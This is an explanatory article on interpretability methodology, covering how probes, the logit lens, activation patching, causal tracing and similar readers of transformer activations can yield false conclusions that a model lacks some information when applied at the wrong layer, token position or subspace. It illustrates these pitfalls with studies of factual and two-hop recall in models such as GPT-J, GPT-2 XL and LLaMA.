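# Reading at the wrong layer, token position or subspace as a source of false absence

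## What a reader of model internals sees, and what "absent" can mean

A large language model predicts text by converting a passage into long lists of numbers, transforming them through a series of layers, and then scoring every possible next word or word fragment. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such models, examine activations to learn what a model represents at a given moment, for instance that a statement is false or that a chess piece is on a certain square. A *reader* is any tool that takes activations and reports what they represent.

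A reader takes its input from one or a few places in the model. Each place, called a *site*, is defined by a layer, a position in the text, and a component of the layer. When a reader finds nothing, the model may not represent the thing in question, or it may represent it at another site, or at the same site in a form the reader does not detect. A *false absence* is the conclusion that a model does not represent something, drawn from a reader applied in the wrong place or in the wrong way. The risk arises because the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, spreads information over many sites and moves it between them along fixed routes.

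### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector, called the embedding, for each token. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, liken the embedding to a definition without context, since "bank" gets the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output.

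A layer contains two components: attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token on its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how both take their input from the residual stream by a linear projection and add their output back into it. The state of a token after layer 10 is therefore the sum of its embedding and everything that the heads and MLPs of layers 1 to 10 have written at that token. It follows, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out, that the residual stream is the only channel through which components pass information across layers and positions.

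Only attention heads carry information from one token to another. Ferrando and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that a head at a given token reads the residual streams of that token and all earlier ones, gives each position a weight, and writes the combined information to the current token's stream. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the head computes a value vector vⱼ from the stream of every visible token j, mixes these into rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ with weights A that sum to one, and adds a projection of rᵢ to the stream of the current token i. The weights determine which tokens the information comes from, while separate matrices determine what the head extracts and in which directions it writes the result. A head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands,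 so two heads can write to the same token in non-overlapping directions.

The last token of a prompt therefore holds no information about an earlier token until an attention head copies it there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can learn that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", because that takes only the current token, but it can't learn anything that depends on the rest of the text. In a full model, each token likewise enters the first layer with no information about the others.

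Depth also limits what a head can copy, as the blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers*. A head in layer 10 reads earlier tokens as they stand on entering layer 10. It cannot read what layer 30 produced at those tokens, even when the model generates text word by word and has already computed it. This restriction lets training process all the tokens of a text in parallel. But it also means that a result that takes 30 layers to compute at an early token is available to later tokens only from layer 31 on, when few layers remain to work on it.

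Within these limits, a model can leave information at the token where it arose and retrieve it at a later token when needed. Elhage and colleagues point out that what a component has written persists unless another component actively removes it. They saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this, clearing directions for other uses. The information need not reach the end of the prompt, where many readers take their input.

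### The main kinds of reader

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a learned weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers train it on activations from texts with known properties, then test it on others. A reader's *subspace* consists of the directions to which it is sensitive. For a two-way linear probe this is a single line, and the probe does not respond to anything at right angles to it. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, trained a probe on the last token's state to recover the answers to yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They tested it on 80 questions whose text contradicts common sense, for example by describing a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In each of eight models, the probe recovered the answer that the text supports at least 96.9% of the time, while the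 models' own Yes or No agreed with the text in only 35 to 52.5% of cases. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 30 to 36 points lower than the real one, which makes it unlikely that the real probe had merely memorised its examples.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output step directly to an intermediate activation, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the next tokens that activation favours. It therefore reads only the subspace that the output step uses, and Elhage and colleagues found that this step interacts mostly with a relatively small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. On Ding and Zhang's questions, the lens scored between 0.50 and 0.58, close to guessing, while the probe was almost always right. Both methods read the last token's state, so the difference lay in the directions they used.

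Activation patching is an experiment in which the researcher runs the model on two prompts, replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, and measures how the output changes. A change shows that later computation depends on what that site carries. Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that the model Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and replaced the last token's state at layer 27 with the state from a matched common-sense question; 57% of the answers became correct. The model has only 28 layers, so this patch replaced nearly everything the output depends on and does little to narrow down where the information came from. Like a probe, a patch tests only the site where it is applied. A patch at the wrong token leaves the output unchanged, even if the model relies heavily on the same information elsewhere.

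The newest readers are trained language models. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a model that describes an activation in words with a model that reconstructs the activation from that description. The describing model receives the activation through a placeholder token in a fixed prompt, according to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Training rewards descriptions that let the second model reconstruct the activation closely. These readers can in principle report anything that words can express, but their input is narrow. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that each of the NLAs it examines works on just one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The baseline NLA in *Evaluating and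 Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reads one layer, receiving the residual stream at one token from layer 24 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B.

### One fact in a grid of 720 states

A model with 36 layers produces 36 × 20 = 720 residual-stream states on a 20-token prompt, counting one per token after each layer. A reader that looks at only one of these states covers 0.14% of them. Including attention outputs and MLP outputs raises the number of sites to 2,160.

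Suppose the prompt is "In the kitchen drawer lies a red key beside two blue coins, and the colour of the key is", where each word is one token and so is the comma. We will track the information that the key is red. The steps below are invented, but the architecture allows them.

The information cannot exist at tokens 1 to 7, because the word "key" comes only at token 8 and no state depends on later text. This rules out 252 of the 720 states. The state at "red" reflects the word "red", but not which thing is red. In layer 4, a head copies the colour from token 7 to token 8, and from then on the state at "key" holds the combination. Nothing further happens to it until layer 22, where a head at token 20, the final "is", attends to token 8 and copies the colour to token 20. In layer 25, some component overwrites the colour at token 8, but this doesn't matter for this prompt because the last token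 already has a copy. If the overwriting had happened in layer 20, the head in layer 22 would have had no colour to copy, and no later layer could have read the earlier state at token 8.

| Site | Reading for "the key is red" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Token 7 ("red"), layer 24 | nothing | the text has not yet mentioned a key |
| Token 8 ("key"), layer 2 | nothing | no head has brought the colour over |
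| Token 8 ("key"), layer 15 | red | the colour has been there since layer 4 |
| Token 8 ("key"), layer 30 | nothing | layer 25 overwrote it |
| Token 19 ("key"), layer 24 | nothing | no head copied the colour to this token |
| Token 20 ("is"), layer 15 | nothing | the colour is still only at token 8 |
| Token 20 ("is"), layer 24 | red | a head fetched it in layer 22 |

The colour of the key occupies 21 states at token 8 and 15 at token 20. These 36 states are 5% of the grid, so a researcher who chose a state at random would miss the colour 19 times out of 20.

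Suppose the prompt instead ends "the colour of the coins is". In these models, the state at a token depends only on the text up to that token, a property that *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses to reconstruct prompts. The first 18 tokens are the same in both prompts, so their states are identical too, and the key's colour is still at token 8. But the model now fetches "blue" at the last token. A reader that read all 36 layers at the last token would report nothing about the key at any of them, although the model would still have the key's colour available for a later question.

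Even at the right layer and token position, a reader can miss the colour by looking along the wrong directions. The word after "key" in this prompt is "beside", so the state at token 8 need not favour "red" as the next token. A logit lens applied there in layer 15 could well list prepositions and verbs, while a linear probe for colours would return "red".

### Four claims that "absent" can make

A statement that some information is absent from a model can mean any of the following:

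- The information is not decodable at this site: a particular reader failed on a particular layer, token and component.
- The information is not decodable at any site by this kind of reader, so that the same reader fails wherever one applies it.
- The model does not use the information in producing its output.
- The information is not recoverable in principle: no procedure of any power could work it out from the activations.

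A single null reading is evidence of absence only at the site that was read. Claiming absence at all sites requires a sweep, which runs the same reader at every site in a stated range, and even then the conclusion holds only for that kind of reader. With a logit-lens sweep alone, Ding and Zhang could have concluded that the text-supported answer was absent in models where a probe finds it nearly every time.

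Whether a model uses a feature is a separate question from whether a probe can decode it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature; the system must be able to exploit that information; exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature; and the state must play a causal part in that behaviour. In Yetman's example, a street map of Toronto carries information about the ink that the printing works had in stock, but someone navigating by the map doesn't use that information. A successful probe establishes only the first condition. Conversely, a head may rely on directions that the probe never learned, in which case the model uses information that the reader could not find.

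A claim that a model uses a direction should also specify what the model uses it for. Ding and Zhang removed their probed direction from the state at layer 27 in 30 pairs of questions, each pair asking about the same cause and effect in opposite order. The difference between the model's output probabilities for the two versions shrank by 96%. Removing a direction derived from nonsense questions shrank it by 32%, and removing a random one had almost no effect. The probed direction therefore helps the model tell the two questions apart. Yet pushing the state along the same direction hardly changed the model's Yes or No answers, and accuracy shifted by at most 0.025. Ding and Zhang rightly treat this second result as a null at a small sample size.

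### Why information is rarely missing in principle

The strongest claim is that the information cannot be recovered at all, and it is almost never true of anything that the input determines. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the argument for BERT, an earlier transformer that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Let S be the sentence, T a property of interest such as a word's part of speech, and R the vectors that BERT produces. The mutual information I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. By the data-processing inequality, no function of S can carry more information about T than S itself.

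Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two sentences share a vector. They consider this mild, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact coincidence has practically no chance of occurring. Under the assumption BERT has an inverse, a function that leads from the vectors back to the sentence. Applying the inequality once in each direction gives

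I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S).

The first and last terms are equal, so all the terms are equal. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does, no matter how badly a probe performs.

In experiments by Pimentel and colleagues, even the best probes they could train missed information that was present. By their theorem, BERT's vectors must carry at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText vectors, which ignore context. But when they trained multi-layer probes on both in eleven languages, the probes recovered slightly less from BERT in six of them. In Turkish, the shortfall was 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the tag. They attribute these shortfalls to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set.

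*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves Pimentel and colleagues' assumption for the decoder-only transformers used today. The squared distance between two different prompts' last-token states is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters (a strong form of smoothness), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. Some parameter setting always gives the two prompts different states, which rules out the first case. Random initialisation therefore has probability zero of producing a collision, where both prompts have the same state, and gradient descent cannot produce one in any finite number of steps. The paper also reports no collisions among the states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after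 the last.

These figures qualify the earlier statement that the last token holds nothing until a head copies it there. Attention gives every visible token some weight, so a trace of the whole prompt reaches the last token in the first layer. But a trace that distinguishes two prompts by a thousandth of a unit is far from a usable record of either. The lesson that Nikolaou and colleagues draw for interpretability, that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing", therefore needs care. It is correct for information about the prompt in the mathematical sense, but that information may not be usable. Their algorithm recovered prompts exactly in every test, but it needs the states of all tokens at a layer, and they leave recovery from the last state alone to future work.

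One exception is later text, about which a state contains nothing beyond what the earlier text makes predictable. Another arises because computers store numbers with limited precision, which Pimentel and colleagues expressly ignore. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves, assuming that positional signals fade with distance, that a sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated once more have final states that grow arbitrarily close as the sequence gets longer. Once the difference falls below the precision of the number format, the two stored states are identical and no reader could tell them apart. This affects long inputs of a special kind, so it does not conflict with the collision tests, which mostly used ordinary text and code.

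### Accessible form

Presence in principle is not worth reporting, because everything the input determines is present in that sense. If a prompt contains a 40-digit number, the number determines its prime factors, so by the argument above the factors are "in" the activations from the start, even though the model may be unable to factor the number. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) makes the same point with encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot break the code.

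Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family V of predictors, for example all linear classifiers. The usable information that an activation Z gives about a property Y is

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z),

where H_V is the uncertainty that remains when the best member of V makes the prediction, without Z in the first term and with it in the second. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, a representation that encodes Y in a highly nonlinear form can have high total information and low usable information. Usable information can also grow with processing, which total information cannot; *Data Checklist* (2024) compares this to the greater ease of learning from embeddings than from raw word sequences. A layer of a transformer adds no new facts about the prompt, but it can turn a fact that only an elaborate computation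 could extract into one that a linear probe picks up.

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to name the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blog's author and the period of a book, under 32 wordings of the question. For almost every wording, the model did better with an NLA's descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than with the text. The descriptions derive from the text, so they cannot contain more information about its author than the text does, but they hold that information in a form the model can use.

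Bazzani and Mossing also found that their NLAs improved little at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and they suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Whether this is right depends on the same distinction. It may well be right if it means that little of this information is in an accessible form. If it means that the information can't be recovered even in principle, it conflicts with the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, because someone with unlimited computing power could recover the prompt from the activations, delete the hint and run the model again.

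A useful statement about absence therefore specifies a reader and a range of sites. Anyone who knows the capital of France can infer Paris from the token "France" before the first layer has run. Only experiments can show at which layer and token the capital first takes a form that a probe, a lens or the model's own later layers can use.

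## Recalling one fact: the answer appears at different tokens at different depths

When GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", it predicts "Seattle". The prompt has nine tokens, and the first four, "The", "Space", "Need" and "le", make up the subject, the entity that the fact is about. With 28 layers, the model produces 252 residual-stream states on this prompt. The last layer's state at "of" has to favour "Seattle", because the output step reads that state. But much of the recall happens earlier, at "le". A reader's result for "Seattle" therefore depends on which token and layer it reads.

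Most of the evidence comes from experiments done between 2022 and 2024 on GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers). Both are small compared with current models, and later work has revised some of the details.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that searches for the states on which a correct answer depends. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it for factual recall. It compares three runs of the same prompt:

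1. In the clean run, the model reads the intact prompt, and the researcher records the state at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of the right answer drops.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the researcher puts back the state from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

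The researcher repeats the restoration run for every token and every layer. If o is the right answer, then

total effect = P(o | clean) − P(o | corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = P(o | corrupted, state restored) − P(o | corrupted).

A state with a large indirect effect carries information that lets the later layers produce the answer, even though the subject's embeddings are still corrupted with noise.

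Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced the Space Needle prompt in GPT-J. The noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, which left plenty of room for restoring a state to raise it. When Meng and colleagues tried noise of one standard deviation of the embeddings instead of their usual three, the corrupted runs differed so little from the clean ones that the effects of single states were hard to see. A trace with too little noise could therefore suggest that no state matters much.

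### An early site and a late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL can recall. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones, and they report a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. They call this region the early site. The late site is at the last prompt token in the final layers, where strong effects are expected because the output is computed from there.

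The best layer varies from fact to fact. Choosing the most effective layer at the last subject token separately for each fact raised the average probability to 19.5%, 11 percentage points above the corrupted runs. Picking a maximum always inflates the average a little, but the increase suggests that using one fixed layer for all facts is a compromise.

Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of individual components instead of whole states. Restoring a single MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect. When they restored ten consecutive layers at once, MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs up to 1.6. At the last prompt token, attention had the larger effect, peaking around layer 32. A researcher who patched one MLP at a time would have concluded that MLPs play no part in recall.

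The state at "le" could have a large indirect effect without containing "Seattle", because it might contain only the restored name, from which later layers look up the city. To distinguish these cases, Meng and colleagues restored a state but froze the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so they had supplied only the input for a lookup that the MLPs still had to perform. States in higher layers kept most of their effect, so by that depth the MLPs had already written the information the rest of the model needed.

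The last subject token isn't always the decisive one. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the state at "Mitsubishi" had a strong effect, while the state at "Electric" had little. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". In these cases the beginning of the name is enough to identify the answer, so a method that reads only the last subject token may miss some of the information the model has.

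### Enrichment, passage and extraction

Causal tracing shows which states matter, but it doesn't show how information moves from one token to another. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) follows this movement in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts that each model completes correctly. The paper describes recall in three steps. Early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the state at the last subject token. Information about the relation, here "is in the city of", passes to the last prompt token. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject token.

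Their main method was to block attention between chosen pairs of tokens. They set the attention weight to zero in every head across a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J, so that no information passed directly from the earlier token to the later one in those layers. They then measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking attention from the last prompt token to the subject tokens reduced the probability by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the relation tokens reduced the probability by 35 to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers.

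The window size affects what this test can detect. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the last token's attention to the relation tokens in only one layer at a time had no significant effect, presumably because the last token can pick up the same information in a neighbouring layer. On its own, that result would have suggested that the last token never reads the relation directly.

The test can also overstate the effect of blocking the subject when a prompt begins with it, because blocking the first token does damage whatever that token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, the largest loss from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, which is still a clear effect.

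In another version, they hid every subject token but one from the last prompt token. The prediction usually survived if the visible token was the last subject token, but its probability typically fell by 50 to 100% if the visible token was an earlier one.

To examine the enrichment, Geva and colleagues applied a logit lens to the last subject token and counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it was well above the share at the first subject token or the last prompt token. This comparison is more informative than the 50% itself, because the measure counts any uncommon word in those paragraphs as an attribute, which gives about 1,100 per subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at the last subject token cut the share by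 about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%.

The lens gives a poor view of this token in the middle layers. For the ice-hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2 XL's top words at layer 25 include "Jr", "era" and "Architects", with none related to hockey. At layer 35 they include "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers". Yet the most influential states under causal tracing in the same model are around layer 15. Geva and colleagues warn that the lens only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers.

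To measure extraction, they applied the lens to what attention adds to the last prompt token. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's queries, the top word in at least one layer was the answer the model went on to give. The figure was 31.3% for the MLP outputs at the same token. When they blocked the last token from attending to any subject token, the attention figure dropped to 30.2%. When they let it attend only to itself and the last subject token, the figure was 44.4%.

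The remaining 31.8% of queries may be false absences. The model answered all of them correctly, but a lens on the attention output never ranked the answer first, even though it was applied at the right token, the last one, in all 48 layers. The MLPs may have supplied the answer, or several layers may each have added part of it.

Before extraction, the answer is even harder to see with this lens. In the cases where attention did put the answer first, its average rank at the subject token was 999.5, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. A few very low-ranked answers may have inflated this average. Still, a researcher who looked for "Seattle" among the top 50 words at "le" could easily miss it, although many of those words would be related to the subject.

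### Reading an attribute from the subject token

A reader built for one relation does much better at the same token. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, derived such readers from the model itself. Let s be the state at the last subject token in some layer and o the final state from which the model predicts the answer. For a fixed relation, the model computes o from s by a complicated nonlinear function. They approximated it by

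o ≈ βWs + b,

where the matrix W contains the derivatives of o with respect to s, averaged over eight example facts, b is an offset, and β is a constant that corrects for W underestimating the size of changes. Applying the output step to the result gives a predicted word.

They tested 47 relations in GPT-J. On almost half of them, this linear formula predicted the same word as the full model for more than 60% of subjects. Applying the output step directly to s, as the logit lens does, worked poorly. So for many relations, s contains the attribute in an accessible form, but along directions that the output step doesn't use.

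For some other relations, every linear method failed. GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of 69 companies in the dataset, but no linear method matched the model's answers for more than 6% of companies at any layer. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that people's names form too large a set for the model to encode linearly at one layer.

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) obtained a different result from the same token in the same model. Their method copies the state at the last subject token in an ordinary sentence and inserts it in place of a dummy word in a new prompt, such as a prompt for the largest city in "x". The model then continues the new prompt. When the task was to name a company's chief executive, this method produced the right name in 47.8% of cases, averaged over the layers from which they took the state, compared with 5.0% for a linear probe.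 The method did significantly better than the probe on six of twelve tasks and significantly worse on one.

The comparison favours Patchscopes. Its answer counted as correct if it appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of insertion layer, and the probe had fewer than 40 training examples for half the tasks. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also point out that the layers after the insertion can add information. A state that only identifies the company might be enough for those layers to produce the name of the person who runs it. The 47.8% therefore shows that the model can get from this state to the name, but the name may not have been in the state already. The linear readers' low scores show only that the name is not available in a simple linear form, not that the state has no bearing on it.

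The same method shows how many layers a model takes to form a representation of a subject. Ghandeharioun and colleagues asked Vicuna-13B to describe the hidden state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". It produced "Country in the United Kingdom" from layers 1 and 2, a description of a royal title from layer 4, and a description of Diana only from layer 6. Someone who read only layer 3, even at the correct token, would have found a country and no person.

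An attribute can also become unreadable at later layers. For the relation "plays the sport of", the linear formula worked in GPT-J from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model erases the attribute to make room for predicting the next word. They support this with the finding that there was no such drop when the prompt had no words between the subject and the sport, which made the sport the next word.

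The same data would also fit if the sport were still present at the subject token, because W measures how much the final state changes when the subject state changes. Once the last prompt token has received the sport, changes at the subject token no longer affect the answer, so W has little left to detect. Two findings at least partly support this explanation. Using their lens, Geva and colleagues still found "football", "NFL" and "quarterback" at the last token of "Joe Montana" in layer 22 of GPT-J. On Ghandeharioun and colleagues' tasks, a trained probe beat their method almost only in the later layers.

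Hernandez and colleagues also tested their formula on prompts designed to make the model give a false answer. One kind of prompt states twice that the capital city of England is Oslo, then begins the sentence a third time. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer on only 2% of 11,891 such prompts, although it answered correctly without the distracting text. The formula, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%. The output alone would have suggested that the model lacked these facts.

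### Three tokens, three reports

The table below applies these findings to the Space Needle prompt. It is inferred from averages over many facts and two models, so the depths are approximate.

| Depth | First subject token ("The") | Last subject token ("le") | Last prompt token ("of") |
|---|---|---|---|
| First few layers | nothing | part of the name, not yet the landmark | nothing about Seattle |
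| Middle layers | nothing | Seattle, for a reader built for locations; the logit lens may miss it | that the prompt asks for a city, but not which one |
| Upper layers | nothing | words related to the landmark; a linear reader for the city may fail | Seattle |

A researcher reading at "The" finds nothing at any depth, because the landmark's name comes later in the text. Reading the early or middle layers at "of" misses the city, although it is already accessible at "le". Someone who read every layer at "of" would find Seattle, but would conclude that it appeared later than it did. If the prompt were about the year the landmark opened, even reading every layer there would miss Seattle, just as it missed the key's colour when the prompt was about the coins. Prompts that need an intermediate fact, such as a landmark's country, add another step with its own timing.

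A reading at "le" can miss the city if it is taken too early, before the model has combined the tokens of the name, or if the reader responds to the wrong directions. A failed reading in the upper layers is harder to interpret, because the model may have overwritten the city or this kind of reader may just have stopped working.

### What editing experiments call into question

Meng and colleagues wanted to know which of a model's weights store a fact, as well as which states carry it. They developed ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On average, edits generalised best to rephrased prompts when they targeted the last subject token in the middle layers, close to the early site. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the MLPs in those layers store the fact.

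Hase and colleagues tested whether edits to a fact succeed best in the layer where that fact's trace is strongest, as expected if the trace shows where the model stores the fact. For 652 facts in GPT-J, the edits did not follow this pattern. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

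ROME's edits may have left little variation for causal tracing to explain, since they achieved 99% of the greatest possible change on average at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tried except the last. Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation was therefore still unexplained, but adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Tracing helped most when the edit taught the model to give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, which is almost the same task as causal tracing.

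These results undermine the use of a trace to infer where in the weights a fact is stored. A successful edit is also weak confirmation of that location, because edits can succeed in layers that played little part in the original recall. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) takes a similar position on retrieval, as its title indicates.

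The results do not undermine the trace as a finding about activations. Restoring the state at the last subject token brings back the answer whether or not anyone can edit the fact there. Hase and colleagues likewise say that a trace shows where states carry factual information while the model runs, which is a different question from where to intervene in the weights. Someone deciding where to place a reader needs the answer to the first question.

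Their average trace points to the early and middle layers, and editors usually work on layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J. But for many of the 652 facts, the strongest MLP effects were outside this range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Reading at layer 9 may be too early for the facts with the strongest effects in later layers.

### Revisions on newer models

The two sites recur in newer models, including some that do not write strictly from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, some of them diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. In the diffusion models, the early peak was weaker and recall was more spread out.

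The early site also appears in diffusion models. In GPT-J, the last subject token is the first one that can attend to the whole name, which is enough to explain why the model combines the name's tokens there. Diffusion models generally let every token attend to every other, so their architecture doesn't impose this site. Part of the explanation may be that Dream, one of the diffusion models, started from the weights of Qwen, an ordinary left-to-right model.

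The role of the MLPs at the early site is less settled. Meng and colleagues had already seen more early attention at the last subject token in GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to recall than the MLPs do. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also finds that early attention contributes in Qwen and Dream, but less than the MLPs do. Either way, a search of MLP outputs alone would miss part of the recall in these models.

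A similar revision applies to extraction. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) repeated Geva and colleagues' tests in several languages. In English, attention at the last token did most of the extraction, as in GPT-2 XL. In most other languages, the MLPs at that token also extracted the answer, often when attention had not already done so. Following Geva and colleagues' results and reading the answer from the attention outputs would therefore work best in English and could make the answer seem absent in other languages.

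Facts that change over time involve another route. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied four open-weight models on prompts where the right answer depends on a date, such as who held an office in a given year. On one route, the date shapes the state at the last subject token, and attention heads read the answer from there. On the other, the last prompt token reads the date directly, and MLPs at that token turn it into a preference for the answer that fits the year. The two routes' contributions add up, and most queries use both in varying proportions.

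For such a fact, reading every layer at the last subject token still captures only part of how the model selects the answer. If the date comes after the subject, the state at the subject token cannot reflect it. That state may favour an office-holder from the wrong year even when the model goes on to name the right one.

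## Recalling a fact through an intermediate one

Completing the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and his spouse is Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Lennon its *bridge entity*. His name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but if a model combines the two facts, its activations should represent him at some point. If a reader fails to find him, it would seem that the model took no intermediate step, so a false absence leads to a wrong account of how the model reached its answer.

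Lennon cannot appear before the token "Imagine", because the model has not yet read the title. At "Imagine" it has read everything it needs for both steps, so the architecture allows either step to happen there or at the final "is". Only experiments can show which token the model uses.

### The bridge entity at one token, the answer at another

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 two-hop questions from the database Wikidata and tested six models. They read the states with Patchscopes, the method used in the single-fact experiments, which copies a state into a new prompt and lets the model continue. The new prompt asked for a short description of what the state represents. They inserted each state into this prompt at every layer and sampled three continuations each time. They counted a state as encoding the bridge entity if any continuation gave that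 entity.

The table covers questions the models answered correctly. It gives the share of cases in which the method found each entity and the average layer where it first did so.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Bridge entity at "is" | Answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
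| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity becomes readable at "Imagine" several layers before the answer becomes readable at "is". To check that information passes between the two tokens, Biran and colleagues blocked attention from "is" to "Imagine" in seven consecutive layers at a time, and looked for the bridge entity at "is" with two readers. At least one of these tests was positive for 78 to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

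As in the single-fact experiments, the layers after the insertion can add information, so the percentages for the bridge entity may be somewhat too high.

In LLaMA 2 13B, the bridge entity is readable at "Imagine" around layer 8, early enough for the model to use it. At the last token, it is readable in 34% of the correct cases, and on average in a later layer than the answer. The same order holds in both LLaMA 3 models. These averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't give the order within any single question. A researcher who read only the last token would naturally conclude that the model goes straight to Yoko Ono and retrieves Lennon afterwards, if at all.

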